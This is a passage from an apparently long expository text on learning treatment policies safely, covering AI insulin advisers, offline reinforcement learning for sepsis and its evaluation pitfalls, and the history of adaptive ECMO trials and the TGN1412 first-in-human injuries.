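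People also have to follow the advice. Participants accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. Only about a third of the InControl group used the system actively. Simulations can easily miss this problem. Khamesian and colleagues assume that patients follow every recommendation, though Kwon and colleagues' simulator allows for patients who don't.

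PEPPER had the strictest safeguards. It capped any dose that departed from the current settings by more than 30%, which affected about 5% of recommendations. Clinicians reviewed new cases twice a week, and only 46% typically entered the system's memory. Many of the rest were unusable because the person had eaten a snack or taken more insulin within five hours of the meal, so nobody could tell what the first dose had done. Excluding these cases kept the system from learning from misleading data, but it also discarded much of what the system had collected. The trial lost ten participants when the maker of its insulin pump left the market.

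Two of the trials, ABC4D and PEPPER, switched each participant from one system to the other halfway through, which makes it easier to detect a difference. Kobayati and colleagues rejected this design even though it would have given them about four times the statistical power. They thought that it would be unethical to undo large dose changes the algorithm had recommended, and that participants might keep using what they had learned after the switch.

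*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, found seven randomised trials, not including McGill's, and reached similar conclusions. The systems appeared safe but were not consistently better than experts or existing devices. One of the clearest gains came from a voice assistant for people with type 2 diabetes that followed dosing rules approved by clinicians. Its users reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. The assistant adjusted doses an average of 7.3 times per person, compared with 1.6 in the control group. Frequent adjustment by a fixed rule may therefore provide much of the benefit people hope to get from controllers that learn.

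### What automated pumps adjust

Closed-loop pumps, also called automated insulin delivery systems, adjust insulin far more often than any of these advice systems. A sensor sends glucose readings to a controller, which changes the flow of insulin every five to ten minutes. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* (Ying, Li and Chen, 2025) reports that these pumps mainly use PID or model-predictive control, both of which are also used in cooling plants.

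Like the adaptive brain stimulators, a pump that gives more insulin at 200 mg/dL than at 120 follows a fixed rule. People still supply some of the information that rule depends on: in most current systems the user has to announce meals, and the Control-IQ system requires the person's weight and total daily insulin, as *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ* describes. In the 2022 pump trial, automatically changing the background rates and carbohydrate ratios was an experimental addition.

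The evidence for this rapid adjustment is much stronger than the evidence for learned advice. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites a 2025 analysis of 65 randomised trials, which found that automated delivery raised time in range by 11.74%. In the trial of automated pumps against injections, people who started with an HbA1c above 8% ended 0.7 points lower with the pump, compared with 0.40 for the McGill system. The comparison is only rough because the populations and control groups differed. But a pump can correct a poor dose within minutes by reducing the flow, whereas someone who has injected a day's background insulin cannot change that dose until the next day.

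Insulin pumps are beginning to use learned controllers, usually ones that finished learning elsewhere. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a neural network trained on about 4.5 million simulated days to copy an existing controller. In 20-hour hotel sessions, people's glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Copying a trusted controller avoids exploration, but gives the network little chance to do better than the original.

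*Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a trial listed on TrialX, tests a component trained by reinforcement learning. Participants first use the original system at home for a week, then go to a hotel for three days of testing.

### Whether the McGill system explores

Kobayati and colleagues call their method a Bayesian optimisation algorithm, the family that includes SafeOpt. SafeOpt deliberately tests settings whose effects are uncertain, whereas the McGill system stays closer to the current dose the more uncertain its estimate of a better one. The published description includes no test doses, so the system adjusts cautiously and does not explore.

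A patient's first week on new settings is still an experiment, as the first week was for the cooling policies trained on logs. But the system is trying to improve control, and any information it gains is a by-product.

This may limit what it can learn. If someone eats the same breakfast and takes the same dose every day, and their glucose stays high until lunch, either the background insulin or the breakfast dose could be too low. Records of identical mornings can't show which. Skipping breakfast once would help, because any rise in glucose that morning could not come from the meal. In practice, people's meals and activities vary, so some of this information arrives without a planned test.

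In interviews after the trial, 7 of 24 participants described using the app to learn by trying things out. One person with low glucose had entered larger and larger amounts of carbohydrate to see when the app would recommend a unit of insulin. These tests were harmless because they involved only the app's calculator.

Deliberate tests might help the McGill system find good doses in fewer weeks, but each test would have a patient take a dose or skip a meal when the system did not expect that to be the best choice. None of the four trials compared learning with and without such tests, so the size of any gain is unknown.

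## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records alone

The McGill system adjusted doses on real patients in small steps. Many sepsis researchers have ruled out even that and use offline learning, in which a program learns only from the records of past patients. The program can't harm anyone while it learns, but it also can't check whether its conclusions are right. In 2018, results from a system called the AI Clinician seemed to show that a policy learned this way could save many more patients than doctors did, but the records contained too little data to support that conclusion.

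Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best balance between the two for a given patient, and practice varies widely.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built a treatment policy from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital.

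1. They took 48 items of information about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They divided up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis into four-hour steps, which gives at most 18 steps.
2. A clustering program sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states, so that patients in the same state had similar measurements.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, one for no drug and four for the quarters of the doses that doctors had given. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.
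4. In 80% of the records, they counted how often each action led from one state to another. They left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
6. From the counts, they calculated the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

The researchers did this 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated performance on the remaining 20% of the records had the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using survival to the end of the hospital stay as the outcome.

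The policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. Patients in the test records received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with the 30% they would have received under the policy. On the scale from −100 to +100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses had been close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the policy needed clinical trials, but that even a small percentage cut in sepsis deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year.

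### Why rare treatments look too good

Many later studies use Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward to expect from taking action a now and the best available actions afterwards. After each recorded step, the program moves the estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all possible actions a′, including those that no doctor took in that state.

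Suppose all 25 actions in some state are really worth 50 points, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 25 estimates will then be about 70 on average. Errors are smallest for treatments with thousands of records, so the highest estimate usually belongs to a rare one. The inflated 70 also enters the target for the state before, and the error spreads backwards through the patient's history. A program that could act would correct the estimate by trying the rare treatment and getting 50, but offline learning leaves the error in place.

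Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that policies learned from sepsis records in the same Boston database tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records contained plenty of evidence that aggressive treatment went badly and almost none about what happened without it.

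The AI Clinician's rule against rare transitions was a simple defence against this problem, but a count of five is still very small. If a treatment kills 30% of patients, five patients in a row will survive it about 17% of the time. A replication on the Boston records suggested that some of the high vasopressor doses the model recommended were based on small samples. The replicated model also predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of a large dose, which is clinically implausible.

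### Marking down what nobody tried

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the problem by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For each recorded state, the most common version is

loss = α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × (Q − target)²

The last part is ordinary Q-learning, and it applies only to actions in the records. The sum in the first part runs over all actions, and its logarithm is close to the highest Q in that state. Making it smaller lowers the Q of whichever action looks best, while the subtracted average raises the Q of recorded actions back up. α sets the strength of both effects.

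Suppose doctors always gave one dose in a certain state, with an average result of 60. The program's initial estimate for a second, untried dose happens to be 90. Ordinary Q-learning leaves that estimate at 90 indefinitely, because no record shows the result of that dose in that state. With α = 5 and a step size of 0.1, conservative Q-learning lowers the estimate by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points per update for as long as it is clearly the highest.

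| Updates | Recorded dose | Untried dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 |
| 10 | 63 | 85 |
| 40 | 65 | 70 |
| 300 | 60 | 55 |

The estimate for the recorded dose rises at first because the extra term pushes it up. Once the untried dose no longer has the highest estimate, both pushes fade and the records bring the recorded dose's estimate back to 60. The policy now chooses the recorded dose. It would do the same if the untried dose were really worth 90, because the method can't tell whether a high estimate for an untried dose is correct.

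Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of a policy is at most its true value, with high probability. More data allow a smaller α. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears at least occasionally in every recorded state, so it doesn't strictly cover a dose that nobody gave. It also assumes that the recorded results are a fair sample of what each action does, which is the harder assumption to meet in a hospital.

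The method did well on simulated robots and video games. With 1% of the recorded play from one game, Q\*bert, it scored 14,012 points, while the better of two earlier methods scored 384. Kumar and colleagues got these scores by running the finished policies in the game, which doctors can't do with a sepsis policy.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of a new policy from records made under an old one. Its basic tool is the importance weight, which counts a patient's history more heavily if the new policy would have been likelier than the doctors to produce it:

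weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ doctors' probability of it)

Suppose a patient's history has two steps. Doctors gave the recorded dose to half of such patients at the first step and a quarter at the second, and the new policy would always give both doses. The weight is (1 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.25) = 8, so this patient's outcome counts eight times. If the new policy would give a different dose at either step, the weight is zero and the outcome doesn't count.

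This method is correct on average, but it has very little data to use when histories are long. If doctors' choices match a new policy's half the time at each of 18 steps, independently, about one history in 262,000 (2¹⁸) matches throughout. The expected number among 17,000 admissions is 0.065, so there would most likely be none. With an 80% chance of matching at each step, about 300 histories would match throughout, and with a 90% chance, about 2,550.

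For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues had their policy choose the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 actions. This keeps every history's weight above zero. But each time a clinician's action differed from the recommended one, the numerator of the weight is multiplied by about 0.0004 instead of 0.99, so a single mismatch makes a history count about 2,400 times less than a match would.

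The effective sample size measures how much evidence is left after weighting. A common formula is (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights). If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the result is 199² / 10,099, or about 4. The estimate is then little better than one from four patients, although the file contains 100.

Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients whose recorded treatment matched a policy built much like the AI Clinician's, with 750 states, 25 actions and four-hour steps. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients matched it and so had a weight above zero. These patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. With one standard method of weighting, the best-scoring policy gave no fluid or vasopressor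 to anyone. The only patients whose histories matched it had never needed either.

Gottesman and colleagues also give a rough way to convert a policy's value into a death rate m: value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m), where γ is the discount factor and T is the average number of steps. The AI Clinician used γ = 0.99, and histories in the Boston records averaged about 14 steps. The doctors' value of 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the actual 16.4% in the test hospitals. The learned policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%, or about 8% if the histories that counted toward the estimate were so short that discounting hardly mattered. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor are very unlikely to prevent half of all sepsis deaths, let alone nearly all of them, so the estimate more likely reflects which patients' treatment happened to match the policy.

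### The lowest death rate at the recommended dose

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients died least often when their doses were close to the recommended ones. A graph of deaths against the difference between the actual and recommended doses is U-shaped, with its lowest point near zero. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, they couldn't tell the three curves apart.

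Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most doses are small, so three of the four dose levels lie close to zero on the graph's scale, and nearly any policy will usually recommend a dose near zero. The difference between the recommended dose and the dose given therefore mostly measures how much the patient received, and so how ill the patient was.

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who developed the AI Clinician, also co-wrote this paper, which came out a few months before their paper on it. Much of the same group later published advice for the field in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019).

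### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) sharply criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They attributed this partly to the evaluation method. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a learned policy that would have chosen a different treatment. A policy can therefore improve its score by disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients.

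Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their program advised no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied, fairly, that this was a different model trained on different patients and that one hand-picked case proves nothing. They defended using survival as the only reward because, in earlier trials, treatments that improved short-term measurements such as blood pressure had sometimes reduced long-term survival. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

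Their answers about the evaluation are less convincing. They agree that the no-drug policy scores well because the method considers only the healthiest patients, but argue that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest form of this bias. But the AI Clinician's score still depends on patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations, and they may be unusual in other ways.

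They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, so the policy consists mostly of treatments that doctors use. But 5% is a low threshold for evaluation, because if doctors match a policy 5% of the time, only one history in 400 matches it for two steps in a row. In another check, they simulated 2.5 million patients treated as the doctors had treated them, and the model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This shows that the model can reproduce the results of the policy that generated its data, but it is little evidence that the model's predictions for a different policy are accurate.

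The recommendations may also depend on arbitrary choices, which would give doctors little reason to follow them. Gottesman and colleagues used a clustering program to sort patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

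A larger database would help with small samples, but not with hidden confounding, which occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a doctor may give a higher dose because a patient looks grey and confused, and the database may record neither sign.

Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 of them look worse at the bedside. Doctors give the high dose to 80 of those 100 and to 20 of the others. Suppose also that the high dose lowers every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points.

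| | Patients who look worse | Patients who look better | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 2 of 20 die (10%) | 34 of 100 die |
| Low dose | 10 of 20 die (50%) | 16 of 80 die (20%) | 26 of 100 die |

In the records, the high dose seems to kill eight more patients in every hundred, but it actually saves ten. Two million patients in the same proportions would produce the same wrong estimate, with a narrower confidence interval. Conservative Q-learning wouldn't correct the error either, because it guards against untried doses and both doses are common in the records. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder. Researchers have to ask doctors what they base their decisions on.

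Komorowski and colleagues anticipated one case in which the records don't show why doctors changed a treatment. Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because they have concluded that a patient can't be saved, and a program might wrongly treat this as an attempt to cure. The researchers therefore left out patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when the data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. But this rule removes only patients who died, so if some of them died because doctors stopped the drug too early, stopping it will look safer in the remaining records than it was.

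Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined this in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, using conservative Q-learning to choose among six kinds of drug treatment. Each patient had only two decisions, yet importance weighting left an effective sample of about 94 because some treatments were far more common than others. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate set of Q estimates for a fixed policy and doesn't need whole histories to match. Using the learning program's own Q values would have made the estimated gains 5 to 131 times as large.

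With a typical reward, the learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days made the result much stronger (p = 0.0002), and it passed a standard check for unmeasured confounders. But both rewards were based mainly on the patient's disability after three months, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee adjusted the second reward by subtracting the result expected from each patient's condition on arrival. The estimated gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero. This is one registry and a different disease, but the AI Clinician's reward was also an outcome unadjusted for initial severity, and sepsis patients differ at least as much in how ill they are when treatment starts.

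### What four-hour steps do to cause and effect

Vasopressors act almost at once. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, then recovers after a vasopressor, within a single four-hour step. The average for that step can show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor, so a program may learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps were "quite coarse" and called them an initial compromise with the available data. Their records also listed laboratory results by the time the sample was taken, so the program could use some results before the doctors had seen them.

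In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (February 2026), Frost, Vaidya and Harris measured how much harm this kind of processing does. They first looked at insulin infusions in real intensive care patients. As recently recommended, they paired each treatment with the measurements from the previous time step, so that a treatment's effects wouldn't get mixed up with its causes. But suppose a nurse finds high glucose at 13:10 and raises the insulin at 13:24. With four-hour steps starting at noon, both events fall in the same step. The processed record then shows a rise in insulin after a normal morning, followed by high glucose, as though the insulin had caused it.

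Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs. We should expect a figure that high, because the typical delay between a high reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same hour about 77% of the time and the same four-hour step about 94% of the time.

They then ran a trial on virtual patients in the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. A moderately skilled program treated the patients, changing their insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three offline methods, including conservative Q-learning, on the resulting records, both as recorded and after resampling. Because the patients were virtual, the researchers could let each learned policy treat new ones and compare the outcome with the prediction.

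With the original timing, conservative Q-learning and one other method clearly outperformed the program that had produced the records, and fitted Q-evaluation predicted their results fairly accurately. With four-hour steps, all three methods did worse than that program, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation, which used the same resampled data, still predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A research team with only the resampled records would have seen good reason to start a trial, even though the policy was harmful.

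The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. The intervals in the simulation were random, whereas doctors step in sooner when a patient gets worse, and the virtual patients had far fewer measurements than real ones. The success with the original timing is also a best case, because the simulated records contained the information the program had used to choose its doses, while a hospital database leaves out much of what a doctor sees. Still, Frost and colleagues found that 43 of 50 offline learning studies in healthcare had used resampled data, so the problem could affect most of the field.

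*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, June 2026) provides a set of records without this fault. It covers 12,209 intensive care patients on insulin infusions and 376,310 decisions, recorded at the times they occurred. Each glucose measurement counts as a decision point because that is when a clinician would be likely to ask for advice, and leaving the infusion unchanged counts as a decision too. A program trained to imitate the clinicians could predict fairly well when they would stop an infusion, which suggests that the records contain many of their reasons. Policies trained with conservative Q-learning scored better than the clinicians, but only by fitted Q-evaluation on the same kind of records. Because the dataset is about insulin, researchers working on sepsis would need to prepare their own records in a similar way.

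### From records to patients

A 2025 study in *JAMA* addressed a narrower question, using reinforcement learning on hospital records to work out when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients with septic shock. A rule for when to start one drug involves far fewer decisions than a policy that sets two doses every four hours, so more patients' histories should match it. That makes the estimate of how well the rule works steadier, but doctors' unrecorded reasons for starting the drug early or late can still bias it.

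Few learned policies of any kind have reached patients. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested their policy in a prospective trial on people, one of them on insulin. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on old records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on how the AI Clinician's advice affects prescribing in 24 patient scenarios. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, also study how advice affects treatment decisions. Such work matters because a policy of this kind would reach patients through their doctors, who may follow its advice, ignore it or change their minds about something else. But a change in prescribing does not show that more patients survive.

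Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do and to look for the best of the decisions in the records. This is sensible, and it could still be useful if some doctors' habits are better than others'. But it also means giving up on any treatment that doctors haven't used. Suppose no doctor in a database ever gave a certain group of patients a vasopressor before any fluid. The records can't show whether doing so would save lives or be fatal, and another million records from the same doctors wouldn't help. To find out, someone has to give the treatment to patients, preferably in a randomized trial.

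## Trials on newborns and volunteers: how medicine limits its own experiments

A randomised trial is also a form of exploration, because some patients will get what turns out to be the worse treatment. Medicine allows such trials but limits who may take part, what doctors may try and how long they may continue. Several of these limits date from experiments that hurt people or left doctors little more certain than before.

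### When a trial is acceptable

A doctor who is sure that one treatment is better can't honestly let chance decide which one a patient gets. Trials therefore require equipoise, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better. There would be few trials if every doctor had to be perfectly undecided, so in 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a looser standard that requires only that experts as a group be divided. Either standard would rule out the boiler controller's random exploration, because the controller kept picking dangerous valve positions long after its records had shown the danger.

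A trial's own results can end equipoise before the trial is over. But stopping as soon as one treatment looks better is a mistake, because the difference may be due to chance. If two treatments are equally good and researchers apply the usual 5% test at five evenly spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. Researchers therefore fix a stopping rule in advance, often with a stricter threshold for early checks. In many large trials, an independent monitoring committee reviews the interim results for each treatment. The doctors who enrol patients don't see these results, so the results can't influence whom they enrol.

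Participants must also consent, knowing that part of the purpose is to learn something, and they may leave at any time. A newborn can't consent, so the parents decide, sometimes within hours.

### One ball of each kind

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) drains blood from a large vein, passes it through an artificial lung and pumps it back, so that a baby's own lungs can rest. By the early 1980s a team at the University of Michigan and its partners had used ECMO on 55 dying newborns, and 56% had survived. The team felt obliged to run a randomised trial but was reluctant to withhold a treatment that might save lives. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the team's compromise, the randomised play-the-winner rule, which gives later patients a better chance of getting whichever treatment has done better so far.

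1. The urn starts with one ECMO ball and one ball for conventional care, which meant a ventilator and drugs.
2. For each infant, the statisticians draw a ball at random and put it back. The infant gets the treatment on the ball.
3. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add a ball for the other one.
4. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, they stop drawing and give every later infant that treatment.

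| Infant | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Treatment | Result | Ball added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ECMO | Survived | ECMO |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Conventional | Died | ECMO |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | ECMO | Survived | ECMO |
| 4 to 10 | 4, rising to 10 | 1 | ECMO | All survived | ECMO each time |
| 11 and 12 | No draw | No draw | ECMO | Both survived | None |

The trial's abstract describes all eleven ECMO infants as randomly chosen, but the last two got ECMO after the random drawing had stopped. The randomized comparison was therefore between nine infants who got ECMO and one who did not.

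Such a lopsided result was quite likely from the start. If every infant on ECMO lives and every infant on conventional care dies, each result adds an ECMO ball, so the kth infant has a 1/(k + 1) chance of getting conventional care. Over ten infants, this gives an average of two controls and about a 36% chance of at most one. Bartlett and colleagues write that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have given an average of 3.1 controls and a 13% chance of at most one.

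The team also handled consent in an unusual way, randomising each infant first and asking the parents' permission only if the draw was for ECMO. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) traces this order to a 1979 proposal by the statistician Marvin Zelen. Bartlett and colleagues argued that conventional care needs no special consent, and that asking beforehand would confuse distraught parents and leave them feeling guilty if their child died. Under this design, the parents of the infant on conventional care had no say in whether their child took part in the experiment.

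### What one death could prove

The randomised part of the evidence is too weak to support Bartlett and colleagues' conclusion that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". If the treatments were equally good and the second infant would have died on either, the urn would have had a 1/22 (4.5%) chance of giving conventional care to that infant and ECMO to the other nine. If we ignore the urn, the chance that a single death among ten infants would fall on the single control is 10%. The usual threshold of 5% lies between the two, and statisticians argued for years about which kind of calculation to use.

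Bartlett and colleagues had a better argument that didn't depend on the random draw. Before ECMO, more than 90% of infants who met the trial's entry criteria had died in their unit. By November 1984, they had given ECMO to 19 infants in a row who met the criteria, including eight after the trial, and all had survived. The calculation behind the rule of three puts the true survival rate above 78.5% with 99% confidence. ECMO is then better if conventional care saves fewer than 78.5% of such infants.

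"Survived" here means that the infant left hospital. Three of the trial's eleven ECMO infants died later, including one who had suffered severe damage from a brain haemorrhage during ECMO and died at 18 months. The argument also relies on old records, and ordinary care improves over time. Dworetz, Moya and colleagues (1989), in *Survival of Infants With Persistent Pulmonary Hypertension Without Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, reviewed hospital records to check whether 80 to 90% of such infants would die without ECMO.

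Two recent reanalyses show how much the decision to stop a trial of ECMO depends on prior beliefs. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) finds that stopping the trial when the investigators did was sensible only for someone who already thought ECMO probably had some effect. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) calculates the best stopping points for a similar trial. If ECMO saves 80% of infants and conventional care saves 20%, the trial typically stops after two infants in each group and declares ECMO superior 83% of the time. But the calculation assumes a prior belief about conventional care roughly equivalent to having seen 16 of 20 infants die while receiving it.

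### Two more trials

The statistician James Ware faced the same dilemma at Harvard. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* recounts that he accepted that a trial with controls throughout would give stronger evidence. But he thought it wrong to keep randomising infants once the results strongly favoured one treatment, so he chose an adaptive design. The trial, reported in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* (O'Rourke et al., 1989), planned to stop randomising after a fourth death. By then, four of the ten infants on conventional care had died and all nine on ECMO had survived. The next 20 infants all got ECMO, and 19 survived.

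In the trial, 28 of the 29 infants on ECMO survived, compared with six of the ten on conventional care, and the difference was reported as significant. But two-thirds of the ECMO infants were not randomly assigned to their treatment. Among the 19 infants in the random comparison, four died, all on conventional care. If the deaths were distributed by chance, all four would fall in that group 5.4% of the time. The trial also cast doubt on the old records, because its entry criteria were supposed to identify infants with an 85% risk of death, but only 40% of those on conventional care died.

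The third trial, the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), was much larger. It enrolled 185 infants from 55 hospitals, and whether each was referred to an ECMO centre was decided at random, without favouring either option as results came in. Of the 93 infants referred, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 who stayed where they were. (The published summary gives these 84 deaths by group but only 83 in total.) The organisers ended recruitment early, in November 1995, on the advice of an independent monitoring committee. About one extra infant survived for every four referred, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death was 0.39 to 0.77.

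### Whether the urn saved lives

The case for the play-the-winner rule is that it protected the infants in the trial. Only one infant went without ECMO in the Michigan trial, compared with 92 in the UK trial. At the ECMO group's death rate, about 24 fewer of those 92 would have died. All three trials favoured ECMO, and people who trusted the first could see the later deaths as a result of trying to satisfy sceptics. *The Parachute Problem* quotes Bartlett comparing this kind of life support to a parachute, which nobody expects to be tested in a randomised trial.

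The case against it is that the first trial persuaded too few people to protect anyone else. Macrae and Field, who worked on the UK trial, write in *Our study 20 years on* (2016) that the poor quality of the two American trials held back the spread of ECMO. Doctors had reason to be careful, because a randomised trial published in 1979 had found no benefit from ECMO in adults. The parachute comparison assumes that ECMO works, which is what a trial is supposed to find out.

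The sceptics were also right about the size of the benefit. The Michigan team had planned for survival rates of 90% with ECMO and 10% without, but in the UK the rates were 68% and 41%. Part of the difference may come from differences between the infants and from the 16% of the referred group who never received ECMO. Even so, a health service that used the Michigan figures to decide whether to pay for specialist centres would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

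A few more controls in the Michigan trial could have made its evidence much stronger. If five infants had received each treatment, and all five on ECMO had lived while all five on conventional care had died, the probability of such a split by chance would have been 1 in 252. That would have meant withholding ECMO from four more infants. But if conventional care was as good as the Harvard results suggest, perhaps only two of the five would have died, and the trial would have been inconclusive.

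*Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) attributes the failure in Michigan to the urn rule's high variability. In 10,000 simulated ECMO trials, the urn rule sent more infants to conventional care than to ECMO 114 times, while a newer adaptive rule never did. By then the first trial had damaged the reputation of adaptive allocation. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), researchers made little use of the method for 20 years after that trial.

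### Six volunteers, ten minutes apart

The newborns were dying, so even a risky treatment could help them. Healthy volunteers in a first test of a drug take on risk with no medical benefit, so the limits on what researchers may do to them are much tighter. Many of those limits follow from one experiment at a London hospital.

On 13 March 2006, a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital gave TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, to people for the first time. Six volunteers received the drug and two received a placebo, with about ten minutes between doses. Within 90 minutes of their injections, all six who received the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction, and their organs then began to fail. They survived after intensive care, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

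The dose was only one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Later research found that some of the immune cells the drug activates in people lack its target in those monkeys, which is probably why the monkeys were a poor guide. In SafeOpt's terms, the researchers had a safe setting for one system and assumed it was safe for another.

Six people were injured instead of one because the doctors left only ten minutes between injections. If a reaction takes 55 minutes to appear, six people have had the drug by the time the first falls ill, whereas only one has if the doctors wait a day between injections. The mistake resembles giving the second insulin dose in the earlier example, except that each new dose went to a different person.

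In 2007, European regulators issued guidance asking researchers to give a new drug to one person first, then wait long enough for a reaction to show before treating anyone else. The older method set the first dose by dividing the highest dose that did animals no harm by a safety factor. For high-risk drugs, the regulators asked researchers to also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, and to start from whichever of the two doses is lower.

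For an antibody, one way to estimate this is from the share of its targets that it will occupy:

share occupied = C / (C + K)

The first dose of TGN1412 gave a blood concentration about ten times the level at which the drug occupies half its targets, so it occupied about 91% of them. A dose about ninety times smaller would have occupied 10%.

These rules limit the speed of exploration and the size of each step, but treating one person first is a weak test of safety. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one unharmed volunteer is compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 95%. The method can detect reactions that affect nearly everyone, as this one did. If a drug harms one person in ten, there is only a 10% chance that the first volunteer will be harmed.

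Waiting also helps only if researchers act on what they see. In January 2016, during a trial in the French city of Rennes, a volunteer who had taken an experimental drug for several days went to hospital one evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five in the group another dose. The hospitalized volunteer died, and several of the others fell ill. In 2017, European regulators revised their guidance to include more detail on when to stop.

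### Raising the dose step by step

Once the first dose seems safe, researchers raise it. In cancer trials, they traditionally treat three patients at a time. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose, and if two or more do, the researchers stop raising it. Each decision is based only on the results at the current dose.

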